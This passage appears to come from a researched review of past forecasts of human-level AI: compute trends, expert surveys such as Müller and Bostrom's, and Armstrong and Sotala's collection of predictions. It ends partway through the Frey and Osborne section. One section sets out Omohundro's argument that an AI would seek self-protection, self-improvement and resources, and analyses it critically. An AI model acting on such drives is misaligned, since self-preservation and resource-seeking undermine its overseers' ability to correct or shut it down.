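Amodei and Hernandez did not give a date for human-level AI or compare their figures with the brain. They named algorithms, data and compute as the three causes of progress, and tracked compute because it was the easiest to measure. In many areas, they wrote, more compute seemed to improve performance predictably. They said past trends could not show how long the growth in compute would last, and forecast cautiously that it would be "a mistake to be confident" that the trend would not continue in the short term. They concluded that work on safety and malicious use should start at once,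 and later added that governments should consider more funding for academic research.

"AI and Compute" also listed important results that had needed little computing power. One was the transformer, introduced in 2017, the network design behind most later language models. Training the original model took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero took. A forecaster who watched only the largest training runs would have missed the transformer, which soon made much larger runs worthwhile.

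In an addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, with little sign of slowing when AI funding fell. This conflicts with Moravec's account, in which AI programs ran at 1 MIPS for thirty years even as computers improved. The conflict may arise partly because OpenAI counted the total computing used to train selected learning systems, while Moravec considered the speed of a typical researcher's machine. OpenAI's estimates for the early systems are also uncertain by a factor of ten, but doubling every two years for thirty years is a rise of more than 30,000-fold, too large for such errors to explain. At least some researchers were using much more computing in 1990 than in 1960, so a lack of computing power cannot fully explain the field's slow progress.

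### What happened to the trend

Compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months for long. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and examined whether developers could go on paying for it. By a rough calculation, if chips gave twice as much computing per dollar every two years, spending had to grow about eightfold a year to keep compute growing nearly twelvefold. OpenAI thought the largest training runs of 2018 used hardware worth a few million dollars. Starting from $5 million, eightfold yearly growth would pass $1 trillion, OpenAI's figure for the world's yearly spending on hardware, in under six years.

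The trend ended much sooner. Had it continued to mid-2020, the largest training runs would have used more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's. OpenAI's own language model GPT-3, one of the largest of that year, took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, roughly twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. In a larger collection of systems from 2012 to 2022, training compute doubled every 5.7 months. The original estimate came from a small sample over a short period, ending with a game-playing program that used an exceptional amount of compute.

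Compute nevertheless continued to grow much faster than Moore's law. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, estimated in 2025 that the training compute of leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling about every five months. It estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than 3,000 times AlphaGo Zero's total, but it would have been about 50,000 times larger still if compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months.

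Training compute has also become a less complete measure of what a system can do. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier and was weaker at many tasks. Developers had found that they could improve results by training models to reason through problems and by letting them use more compute while answering. As in chess, better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance.

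Some forecasters still date human-level AI by computing power, but they now combine hardware prices with investment and the compute used for training. Sarma and colleagues say that the central estimates of such models fall in the 2030s and that independent researchers should test the models' assumptions. The models still depend on a guess about how much computing human-level AI needs. If compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold error in that guess moves the date by less than three years, compared with thirteen at the two-year doubling time of Moravec's early data. But if spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips and algorithms improve, and the same error moves the date by many more years.

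## Conference polls and the Müller and Bostrom survey, 2006 to 2013

Donald Michie asked researchers in 1972 when human-level AI would arrive. *AI Timeline Surveys* (AI Impacts, 2015) lists no other survey on the question until 2005, when Bainbridge polled 26 contributors to reports on the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Few of them worked on AI. Their median estimate for when people could build a machine equivalent to the human brain was 2085. In 2007 the futurist Bruce Klein ran an online poll that drew 888 replies, and the median answer was between 2030 and 2050.

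Most of the polls that followed took place at conferences, where organisers could easily find respondents. The results therefore depended heavily on who attended.

### The vote at Dartmouth

In July 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a three-day conference to celebrate the 1956 summer project. The conference also aimed to assess how far AI had come and where it was going (Moor 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). The audience, which included every surviving participant from 1956, answered multiple-choice questions with wireless voting devices. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom later obtained them and published some of them.

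One question was about the earliest date at which machines would simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of 123 voters, 23 chose a date within fifty years, 50 (41%) chose more than fifty years, and 50 chose "never".

The question echoes the proposal for the 1956 project, but "every other aspect" is a demanding target. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014), Luke Muehlhauser suggested that some voters took it to include consciousness. Another vote that day supports him. Only 15 of 110 voters thought that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. If these 110 were all among the 123, at least 22 of the 50 who said "never" to the first question expected people to reach that understanding eventually, so they must have had some other reason to doubt that machines would simulate every aspect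 of intelligence.

Muehlhauser also suspected that many of the voters were students. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for 25 young postdoctoral researchers to attend (Dartmouth College, 2006). They alone cannot explain the result, because even if all 25 chose one of the two latest options, so did 75 of the other 98 voters. But students may have voted too, and the counts do not separate them from experienced researchers.

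### Two polls of enthusiasts

A small minority of AI researchers in the 2000s worked directly on human-level systems, under the name artificial general intelligence (AGI), and held their own conferences. In *How long until human-level AI?*, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) surveyed 21 participants at one of these, AGI-09 in Washington in March 2009, about four milestones. Seventeen of the participants were doing AI research. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) gives the medians for three of the milestones.

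| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a third-grade school exam (for children of about nine) | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| Passing a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Doing Nobel-quality research | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |

Nobody expected the fourth milestone, superhuman intelligence, to come before the others, but participants disagreed about the order of the other three. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) quotes one who thought Nobel-level science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passes for a person has to hide its superior abilities and imitate human failings. Another thought the school exam might come first, through advances in language processing that did not produce anything as intelligent as a child.

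The second participant was close to what happened. Language models could pass exams well above third-grade level by the early 2020s, before the median date of 2030. They have also passed five-minute Turing tests, but it is less clear that this fulfils the AGI-09 forecast. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, when some participants asked which version of the test to consider, the organisers told them to think of an hour-long one, since chatbots might trick their way through five minutes.

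Baum and his co-authors also asked what would happen if AGI research received $100 billion a year. (A typo made this $1 billion on some forms.) Participants' forecasts moved by only a few years. Many expected progress to come from theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several thought so much money would slow the field by turning researchers into administrators. Goertzel and colleagues considered these doubts sincere, because the participants stood to gain from the funding. But the doubts look mistaken in hindsight, since much of the later progress came from systems that required enormous spending on computing power.

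In January 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled participants at a conference on machine intelligence organised by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They collected 35 forms, from about 41% of participants. They asked when there would be a machine that could replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median answers were 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. Two respondents thought such a machine was impossible.

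These dates are later than those from AGI-09, especially the last, but the target was harder than a Turing test. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that respondents selected themselves and that some came in groups whose members probably shared opinions. They advised readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt".

They also asked how likely IBM's Watson computer was to beat the human champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which would be settled within a month. The median probability was 64.5%, and individual answers ranged from 30% to 90%. Watson won, which gives the median forecast a Brier score of 0.13, but a forecast made a month ahead about an existing machine is little evidence of whether the same people could predict when human-level AI would arrive.

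### How Müller and Bostrom ran their survey

Vincent Müller and Bostrom, both philosophers at Oxford, wanted a larger sample than the earlier polls had and less specialised respondents. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they approached about 550 people in four groups:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki, which Müller had organised. Most were theorists, and many were sceptical of claims that progress would be easy.
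- AGI: participants in two conferences on AGI held together in Oxford in December 2012, one organised and the other hosted by the authors. Most did technical work, with general AI as their goal.
- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers.
- TOP100: the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft Academic Search. Most did technical work, and they were older than the average academic.

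Müller and Bostrom emailed each person a unique link to an online form, then sent up to two reminders ten days apart. For the Greek association, they had only a mailing list, so they could not tell who had replied. Someone in two groups received one invitation, but their reply counted in both, so the 170 replies may come from slightly fewer than 170 people.

Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". They coined the term because they thought familiar ones such as "artificial general intelligence" or "singularity" would associate the survey with a particular camp. They first asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, so that respondents would consider what it involved before estimating when it would arrive. Respondents then gave the years by which they thought HLMI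 had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming science continued without major disruption. They could also answer "never".

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI | 72 of 111 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| EETN | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
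| All | 170 of about 549 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The years are medians, and they exclude people who answered "never". Only seven people gave that answer for the 50% chance, too few to change the median much. For the 90% chance, 28 did, or about one in six. Counting those 28 as later than any date would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the dated answers, so 2075 is too early as a summary of everyone's opinion.

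Some respondents also contradicted themselves. About 18% ticked a statement that no method would ever contribute to HLMI, but only 4% answered "never" when asked by what year HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. Most of the people who ruled out every method must have given a date or left the question blank.

### Why the answer was 2040

The survey's combined median was 2040, which is the figure people usually quote. Respondents from the AGI conferences also had a median of 2040, while the other three groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The AGI group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, or 42%, which lowered the combined median to match its own.

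They supplied so many responses because they had the highest response rate, not because anyone had decided their opinions deserved the most weight. If they had replied at the same rate as the most-cited authors, about 32 of them would have responded, and the combined median would probably have been later. The average of the four groups' medians, which gives each group equal weight, is 2047.

A difference of seven or ten years is small compared with the spread of individual answers. Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the result as "around 2040-2050", which is a better summary than the single year. The difference matters mainly to readers who want to know what leading AI researchers thought, as opposed to people trying to build AGI.

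AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* does not show this difference. It lists the medians for the most-cited authors as 2022, 2040 and 2075, probably because someone copied the wrong row. Those are the paper's figures for all four groups combined.

### Superintelligence and its effects

Müller and Bostrom next asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point, and to estimate how likely it was that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that, and within thirty years. They also asked respondents to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table gives medians for superintelligence and means for the long-run effects, with the two good outcomes combined.

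| Group | Superintelligence within 2 years | Within 30 years | Good or extremely good | Neutral | Bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 10% | 60% | 41% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 53% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 5% | 55% | 61% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% | 60% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| All | 10% | 75% | 52% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

The mix of groups affects these answers even more than it affects the dates. According to the paper's abstract, experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. That fits the combined median of 75%, but the most-cited authors put the chance at 50%.

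The abstract also puts the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three. The PT-AI and AGI groups gave roughly that estimate, but the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors put it at about one in five. The Greek researchers gave the worst outcome 6% and the most-cited authors gave it 8%, compared with 24% in the AGI group. Even the lower figures are high for an existential catastrophe, so Müller and Bostrom's conclusion that the risks deserve research does not depend on the AGI group's answers.

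Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups, but they count the AGI group as theoretical after saying that the vast majority of its members did technical work. People in the theoretical groups had also attended Müller and Bostrom's conferences, while most people in the technical groups had not. Those conferences may have attracted people already worried about AI, or the discussions there may have made them worry.

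### Selection and familiarity

The most serious objection to the survey is that people who thought HLMI was impossible or a confused idea had little reason to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused, saying "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". The invitation had asked people to reply "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided".

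Müller and Bostrom tried to measure this bias. They randomly picked 28 people who had not replied, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The one from PT-AI gave later dates than that group's medians, while the two most-cited authors gave much earlier ones, averaging 2015, 2025 and 2030 for the three probabilities. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for confidence.

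It was too small to be much use. The other 25 people refused or ignored a personal request, and people who shared Dreyfus's view would have been among the most likely to do so. Of the 100 most-cited authors, 29 replied, and about 15 of those gave 2050 or earlier for a 50% chance. Depending on what the other 71 thought, the share of all 100 who would have given such a date could be anywhere from 15% to 86%. For the Greek association, the range is 5% to 95%.

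An article from MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called most such surveys unhelpful because their samples are strongly biased. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, is less critical. It compares public predictions by AGI researchers with those by other AI researchers and estimates that selection for optimism moves the median by a few decades at most. A comment in the discussion adds that the direction of the bias is known, so a survey can still provide a lower bound, since human-level AI should arrive no sooner than the respondents expect.

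The lower bound holds only if the enthusiasts are no better informed than everyone else. As AI Impacts points out, AGI researchers are probably more optimistic than others, but they also work on the most relevant problems. The bound also depends on the respondents' dates being about right without the selection bias, and researchers can underestimate progress in their own field.

Whether respondents knew the organisers is a separate concern, because it affected who replied. The two groups that had attended Müller and Bostrom's conferences had response rates of 49% and 65%, compared with 29% and 10% for the others, and supplied about two thirds of all replies. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge this, and assume that most people in the other two groups did not know them. Familiarity alone does not seem to have produced early dates, since the PT-AI group knew Müller and still had a median of 2048.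 But people who did not know the organisers could also guess their interests. Müller and Bostrom kept loaded terms out of the definition, but in the invitation they told the most-cited authors that the answers would go into a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

### What "most professions" left open

Müller and Bostrom regretted leaving "most" unexplained, but they gave two reasons for using the definition. It describes what a machine can do, so people don't have to agree on what intelligence is, and a machine that met it could very likely pass a Turing test.

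The definition also sets no limits on cost or training, so a machine that does a lawyer's work for a thousand times a lawyer's fee would count. Open Philanthropy complained that forecasts of HLMI rarely specify the capability precisely. As an example of a precise target, it suggested that someone interested in jobs could ask about machines that replace workers of median skill in 70% of occupations, after a year of training and at the cost of a human worker.

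The vagueness also made the survey hard to repeat, which Müller and Bostrom had hoped to do. The organisers of the larger 2016 survey changed the definition, partly because, according to AI Impacts, they feared that earlier respondents had taken HLMI to mean a fairly low level of performance. The 2016 survey produced later dates, but nobody could tell how much of the change came from the new wording.

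### Checking the 10% year

The median respondent saw a 10% chance of HLMI by 2022. At the end of that year, no machine could do most human professions, even on a generous reading, since many involve physical work that robots could not do.

An event given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so this outcome neither confirms nor refutes the forecast. The 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for a forecast of 1% and 0.06 for a forecast of 25%. One outcome cannot show which of these three probabilities was the best estimate. The number of respondents, 170, doesn't help, because they were all forecasting the same event.

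HLMI had not arrived by 2022, which counts against anyone who was nearly certain that it would. If it had arrived by then, that would have suggested that the respondents as a group were too cautious.

Later dates may be harder to check, because people now disagree about whether human-level AI exists. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four academics at its San Diego campus believe artificial general intelligence has already arrived. Even if they are right about intelligence, the survey's question is whether machines can do most professions. To settle that, somebody would have to choose the professions, find typical workers and compare their results with the machines'. If such a machine appeared in the late 2020s, the date would fall between the group's 10% and 50% years, and the forecast would have been reasonable.

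Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to produce well-founded predictions. They didn't ask about nearer milestones, such as the school exam at AGI-09 or Watson's quiz match, so their respondents' forecasting ability can't be tested much before the 2040s unless HLMI arrives first.

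## Armstrong and Sotala's collection of 95 predictions

Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala, of the research group MIRI, studied forecasts that people had already published, whereas Müller and Bostrom asked for new ones. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), they concluded that experts contradicted one another, favoured dates 15 to 25 years ahead, and made forecasts that looked just like those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace found a spreadsheet error behind the comparison with non-experts. Others have since questioned how well the collection represents opinion in the field.

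### From a statement to a year

MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for statements about the future of AI. They found 257 from 1950 to 2012, and Sotala categorised them. According to Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012), the definition of a prediction was broad enough to include philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the statements gave a date for human-level AI or could be read as giving one.

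Very few of the 95 named a year with a 50% chance attached. Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, lists the rules by which he turned each statement into a single year:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% probability, he took that year.
- For a survey of experts, he took the median expert's answer.
- For a date that referred only to a lesser system, such as a childlike AI, or to a superintelligence, he used the date unchanged. There were few of either, in roughly equal numbers.

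A phrase like "within thirty years" could mean a date thirty years away or a range between now and then. If the range is represented by its midpoint, the two readings differ by fifteen years. Armstrong used the surrounding text to judge which one was meant.

*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later reanalysis by AI Impacts, objects that Armstrong's rules can make people who say "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" seem to disagree by fifty years, when they probably do not. AI Impacts recorded up to two years for each statement: the earliest year by which the speaker implied that AI was more likely than not, and the latest year at which they implied that it was less likely than not. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "AI will not be here by 2080" gives only the second, 2080. This method also distorts some predictions, since it records someone who says that AI will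 obviously exist by 3000 as predicting 3000.

The choice of method makes little difference to the median prediction. Armstrong's median was 2030, while AI Impacts' medians were 2037 for the likely year and 2033 for the unlikely year.

Armstrong put the data online and invited others to make their own estimates, advising them to set their rules before they started. The 95 predictions include one he made himself in 2007, that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted it as a non-expert prediction and said he no longer stood by it.

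### Why experts might do badly

Armstrong and Sotala had a theoretical reason to expect poor forecasts. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau had listed the features of tasks on which experts tend to do well or badly. They tend to do well when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts and analyse it objectively, and when they soon learn whether they were right. Forecasters of human-level AI seldom get that feedback, and they are predicting a single event involving a machine that nobody has built. The only feature on Shanteau's list that clearly favoured them was that people expect some errors in such forecasts.

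Forecasters could still break the problem into parts or make interim predictions to test themselves. Armstrong and Sotala found that some did, including Ray Kurzweil and Robin Hanson, but that a surprisingly large number relied on their feelings. They gave I. J. Good's 1962 forecast and Armstrong's own as examples of the latter.

Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind" from "insight". Grind is work that will reach its goal if people put in enough effort and money, and managers can often estimate how long it will take. Even video games, which need a lot of creative work, usually appear without enormous delays. Insight is much harder to schedule. Mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, even though they know exactly what needs proving. If AI requires new ideas, forecasters do not know what those ideas are. People who predict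 when AI will arrive from the growth of computing power assume that grind is enough, often without arguing for it.

This argument is a reason to distrust confident dates, but not to move experts' forecasts later, because it does not show whether experts will predict too early or too late. It applies less to forecasts based on a measured series, such as those of chess ratings, where each year's results provided some feedback.

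### The patterns in the dates

Experts' predicted dates were often fifty years apart. Seven of the 95 predictions were for dates after 2100, and three of those came from people labelled as experts. Armstrong and colleagues later calculated that, without these seven, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. Some of this spread arises because people were writing at different times, since someone who expected AI in twenty years would have predicted 1980 if writing in 1960 and 2030 if writing in 2010.

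The number of years between a prediction and its date was less scattered.

| Label | Predictions | 16–25 years ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 62 | 21 | 34% |
| Non-expert | 33 | 13 | 39% |
| All | 95 | 34 | 36% |

Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster among experts weak evidence that experts prefer this range. One explanation they considered is that predicting AI in about twenty years makes a forecaster's work seem important, while nobody can prove the prediction wrong during the forecaster's career. Their data cannot be used to test whether forecasters have this motive. The rules for interpreting predictions may also have enlarged the cluster, because treating "within forty years" as a range and taking its midpoint gives a forecast of twenty years.

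The similarity between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, even if the labels are right. In samples this small, chance alone would produce a gap of at least ten percentage points about one time in three, so a modest real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Armstrong and Sotala also acknowledged that experts might still be more accurate. Two groups can have the same spread of waiting times even if one predicts the date of the event more accurately.

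By 2012 the dates of 15 predictions had passed, most of them from before the AI winter of the late 1980s and 1990s. Their forecast waits for AI were similar to those in the other predictions, so Armstrong and Sotala thought it likely that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. In his earlier post, Armstrong had noticed that only predictions from the 1990s onward placed AI more than fifty years ahead. He explained that early pessimists tended to call AI impossible instead of giving a date. The early predictions therefore leave out some of the most pessimistic people.

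A predicted wait that never gets shorter is a bad sign for a field's forecasts. If people expected AI in twenty years in 1960 and still did in 2010, their predicted date had moved from 1980 to 2030. But a group that always predicts AI in twenty years will eventually be right, and its earlier failures don't show when. Forecasters who chose 16 to 25 years in 2011 or 2012 were predicting dates between 2027 and 2037, which are all still in the future.

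### Whether people place AI just before their own deaths

In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed the Maes-Garreau law, named after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people tend to predict that an exciting technology will arrive near the end of their own lifetimes. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Maes's study of people who had publicly predicted uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer. She compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn 70. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Kelly that the years matched for every person, but nobody kept the data.

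Sotala tested the law on the new collection by comparing each predicted date with the forecaster's expected year of death. He first assumed a lifespan of 80 years and found that six of 37 people (16%) had predicted AI would arrive within five years of their expected death. The 2012 paper found 12 of 55 predictions (22%) in that range. Most people had predicted that AI would arrive either well before or well after their expected death.

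Such counts can mislead, because some predicted dates will fall near a forecaster's death by coincidence. A 50-year-old who expects AI in thirty years picks the year of their 80th birthday whether or not they are thinking about death. The median prediction in the first count was only two years after the forecaster's expected death, but for this reason it may not support the law.

Comparing people of different ages is a better test. Under the law, a 30-year-old would tend to predict AI in fifty years and a 60-year-old in twenty, so predicted waiting times should fall steeply with age. AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and predicted waiting time (−0.017).

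The law might still hold for predictions of uploading. People would presumably bias their forecasts because they hope to escape death, and uploading could save them directly, while human-level AI might not. The result for AI is evidence against only one kind of wishful thinking. AI Impacts also suggested checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner.

### Who was in the collection

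AI Impacts cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. It removed survey results, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, some entries that were not about general AI, and some that the collectors had gathered in a biased way. It also added a few missing predictions. Armstrong's median year stayed at 2030 after these changes.

Muehlhauser then looked at who had made the 65 forecasts.

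| Group | Forecasts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 | 8% |
| Futurists who emerged in the 1990s | 18 | 28% |
| People interviewed by Alexander Kruel, 2011–2012 | 23 | 35% |
| Others | 19 | 29% |

(Muehlhauser prints 29 as the number of others, but that would bring the total to 75. He probably copied the percentage.)

The futurists knew one another. Many took part in mailing lists about the singularity and the use of technology to enhance people, such as Extropy Chat and SL4, and the rest regularly talked or wrote to those who did. Kruel, who shared these interests, put roughly the same questions to a more varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, the historian Richard Carrier, and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind. Most of the interviews appeared on Less Wrong, a website created by MIRI, which had also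 paid for the search. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors from another social network, such as machine learning researchers, would have found quite different forecasts.

The predictions' origins weaken the claim that forecasters in every period have favoured the same waiting time for AI. More than a third of the edited collection comes from one interview series, and another quarter from people who had discussed the subject together. AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waiting times: the shares expecting AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, so the similarity is unsurprising.

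The six earliest predictions in the edited collection all had waiting times shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability of this would be 1 in 64. The first AI researchers who published dates therefore seem to have been more optimistic than later forecasters.

Grace also saw a problem in how Armstrong and Sotala treated Michie's 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists. They counted it as a single prediction because their rules reduced any survey to its median expert. AI Impacts dropped the poll because it considered survey medians and individual statements to be different kinds of evidence. This makes the collection more consistent but leaves out the best evidence of what researchers thought in the 1970s.

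AI Impacts compared seven sets of survey answers with statements by similar people to estimate how far optimists are over-represented among people who publish forecasts. The surveys gave dates roughly a decade later. Participants at the AGI-09 conference, for instance, gave a median date of 2040, compared with 2033 for public statements by AGI researchers. The comparison is imprecise because about half the surveys gave no later dates than expected, and Kruel's interviews appear on both sides of the comparison.

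### The spreadsheet error

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The data had a column headed "expert authority", one of eight that recorded how a person had arrived at a prediction. In that column, 62 predictions were marked and 33 were not, the same as the numbers of experts and non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala's paper.

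A mark in the column seems to have meant that the prediction rested on unexplained expert opinion, the forecaster's own or someone else's. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who repeated what researchers had told him counted as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article about Shakey, was among the experts, while the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel were not. Five people, including Kurzweil, Good and Hans Moravec, counted as experts for some predictions and non-experts for others. Grace thought that only about ten of the 95 labels were obviously doubtful for this reason, but another thirty were doubtful for other reasons. She concluded that little could be learned about experts from the comparison.

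Armstrong then recounted the edited data, using AI Impacts' division of forecasters by field.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers and futurists now appear to have expected AI much sooner than other AI researchers did, and people outside all three groups expected it latest. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions. If those are the group sizes, the 13% for "others" is a single prediction.

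He thought every group except "others" still clearly preferred dates 10 to 25 years away. The preference is weaker than in the original paper, where 36% of predictions fell within a ten-year band; here the same share is spread over about fifteen years. Some of the change may come from AI Impacts reading the statements differently. Among AI researchers outside AGI, nearly as many predicted dates more than 75 years away as predicted dates 10 to 25 years away.

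In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and explained that there had been a misunderstanding about what his coded data meant. He maintained that the paper's main conclusion, that experts predict AI's arrival poorly, was still supported because experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychological research suggests that this is the kind of task experts do badly.

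That evidence justifies wide margins of error, since most of the experts must be wrong if they disagree by decades. But it doesn't show that experts know no more than anyone else, because the comparison meant to show this no longer holds. The evidence against the Maes-Garreau law is unaffected, as it never depended on the labels. The clustering of predictions around twenty years ahead still appears, but less strongly. Sarma and colleagues listed it in 2026 as a possible "moving horizon" bias and warned that the data were limited.

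### Splitting a prediction into claims

Armstrong and Sotala's 2014 follow-up with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh appeared before Grace found the error, and it repeats the finding about experts. Most of the paper, however, is about how to assess predictions that cannot be reduced to a year. Armstrong and colleagues restate such a prediction so that evidence could prove it false, separate its weaker claims from its stronger ones, and look for the unstated assumptions each claim depends on.

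One of their five case studies is a 2008 paper on "AI drives" by Steve Omohundro, a specialist in mathematics and machine learning. He argued that AI systems would develop certain motives even if nobody had programmed them in. A superintelligent chess computer built only to play well would try to improve itself, protect itself and gain resources, because all of these would help it win. Armstrong and colleagues divide the argument into two claims:

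- An AI of an ordinary design *could* develop such drives.
- An AI of an ordinary design *very probably would* develop them.

They consider the weaker claim almost certainly true. Each step Omohundro describes helps the machine towards its existing goal, so nothing in its programming would stop it from taking that step.

The stronger claim needs more support. Humans are a possible counterexample, since many do not try to become more rational and some turn down power. To defend the claim, Omohundro would have to assume either that AI systems will have motives unlike those of many people, or that people would also develop the drives if they became superintelligent.

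Omohundro also expected AI systems to remake themselves as expected utility maximisers, agents that give every outcome a value and choose the action with the best average result. He based this on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which implies that other agents can exploit anyone whose choices do not fit this pattern. Armstrong and colleagues reply that being exploitable in theory may do little harm in practice. People fall for extended warranties but rarely lose everything through repeated tricks. A machine might also decide that the change was too risky, because it could permanently lose any values it left out of its formula for valuing outcomes. The stronger claim assumes that the benefits outweigh these dangers, which is most plausible where competitors are ready to exploit any weakness. It also assumes that such machines would be similar enough for general statements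 about them to hold, and that they would pursue power and resources at the expense of almost everything else.

A single machine that developed the drives would establish the weaker claim, but testing the stronger one would require examining many designs and counting how often the drives appeared. Armstrong and colleagues think Omohundro's argument would be useful even if the stronger claim is false. Designers could treat it as a simplified model, as economists treat supply and demand curves, and explain how their own systems would depart from it.

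Each added condition makes a prediction more likely to be true but less informative, and someone who splits up a prediction may end up testing a claim its author never made. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that machines could not match human minds, because any sufficiently complex, consistent formal system contains a true statement it cannot prove. Armstrong and colleagues extract from this the prediction that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. That prediction is easier to test, but confirming it might not support Lucas's conclusion at all.

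The choice of cases raises another doubt. When Armstrong announced the paper on Less Wrong in 2014, a reader objected that Hubert Dreyfus had been included because he turned out to be partly right, which would make outsiders look better than they usually are. Someone replied that the 1956 Dartmouth conference was just as famous and had been very wrong. Armstrong and colleagues found that in 1965 their own tools would have wrongly rated the Dartmouth proposal as more reliable than Dreyfus. The proposal did better on every sign of reliability the tools use, since its organisers were experts who had built or studied computers and had broken their plan into parts, while Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in AI.

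## Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47% of US jobs were automatable

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. They asked which existing occupations machines could take over, given recent advances in machine learning and robotics, and did not try to predict when human-level AI would arrive. They cited Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper as evidence that predicting technological progress is notoriously difficult, and gave the *Life* quotation that Minsky denied as an example.

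Labour economists had usually assumed that computers could replace people only in routine tasks, those that follow explicit rules. In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated to reduce to rules. Six years later Google announced that it had modified several cars to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne concluded that programs able to learn patterns from data could do almost any task, routine or not, unless it ran into one of three obstacles:

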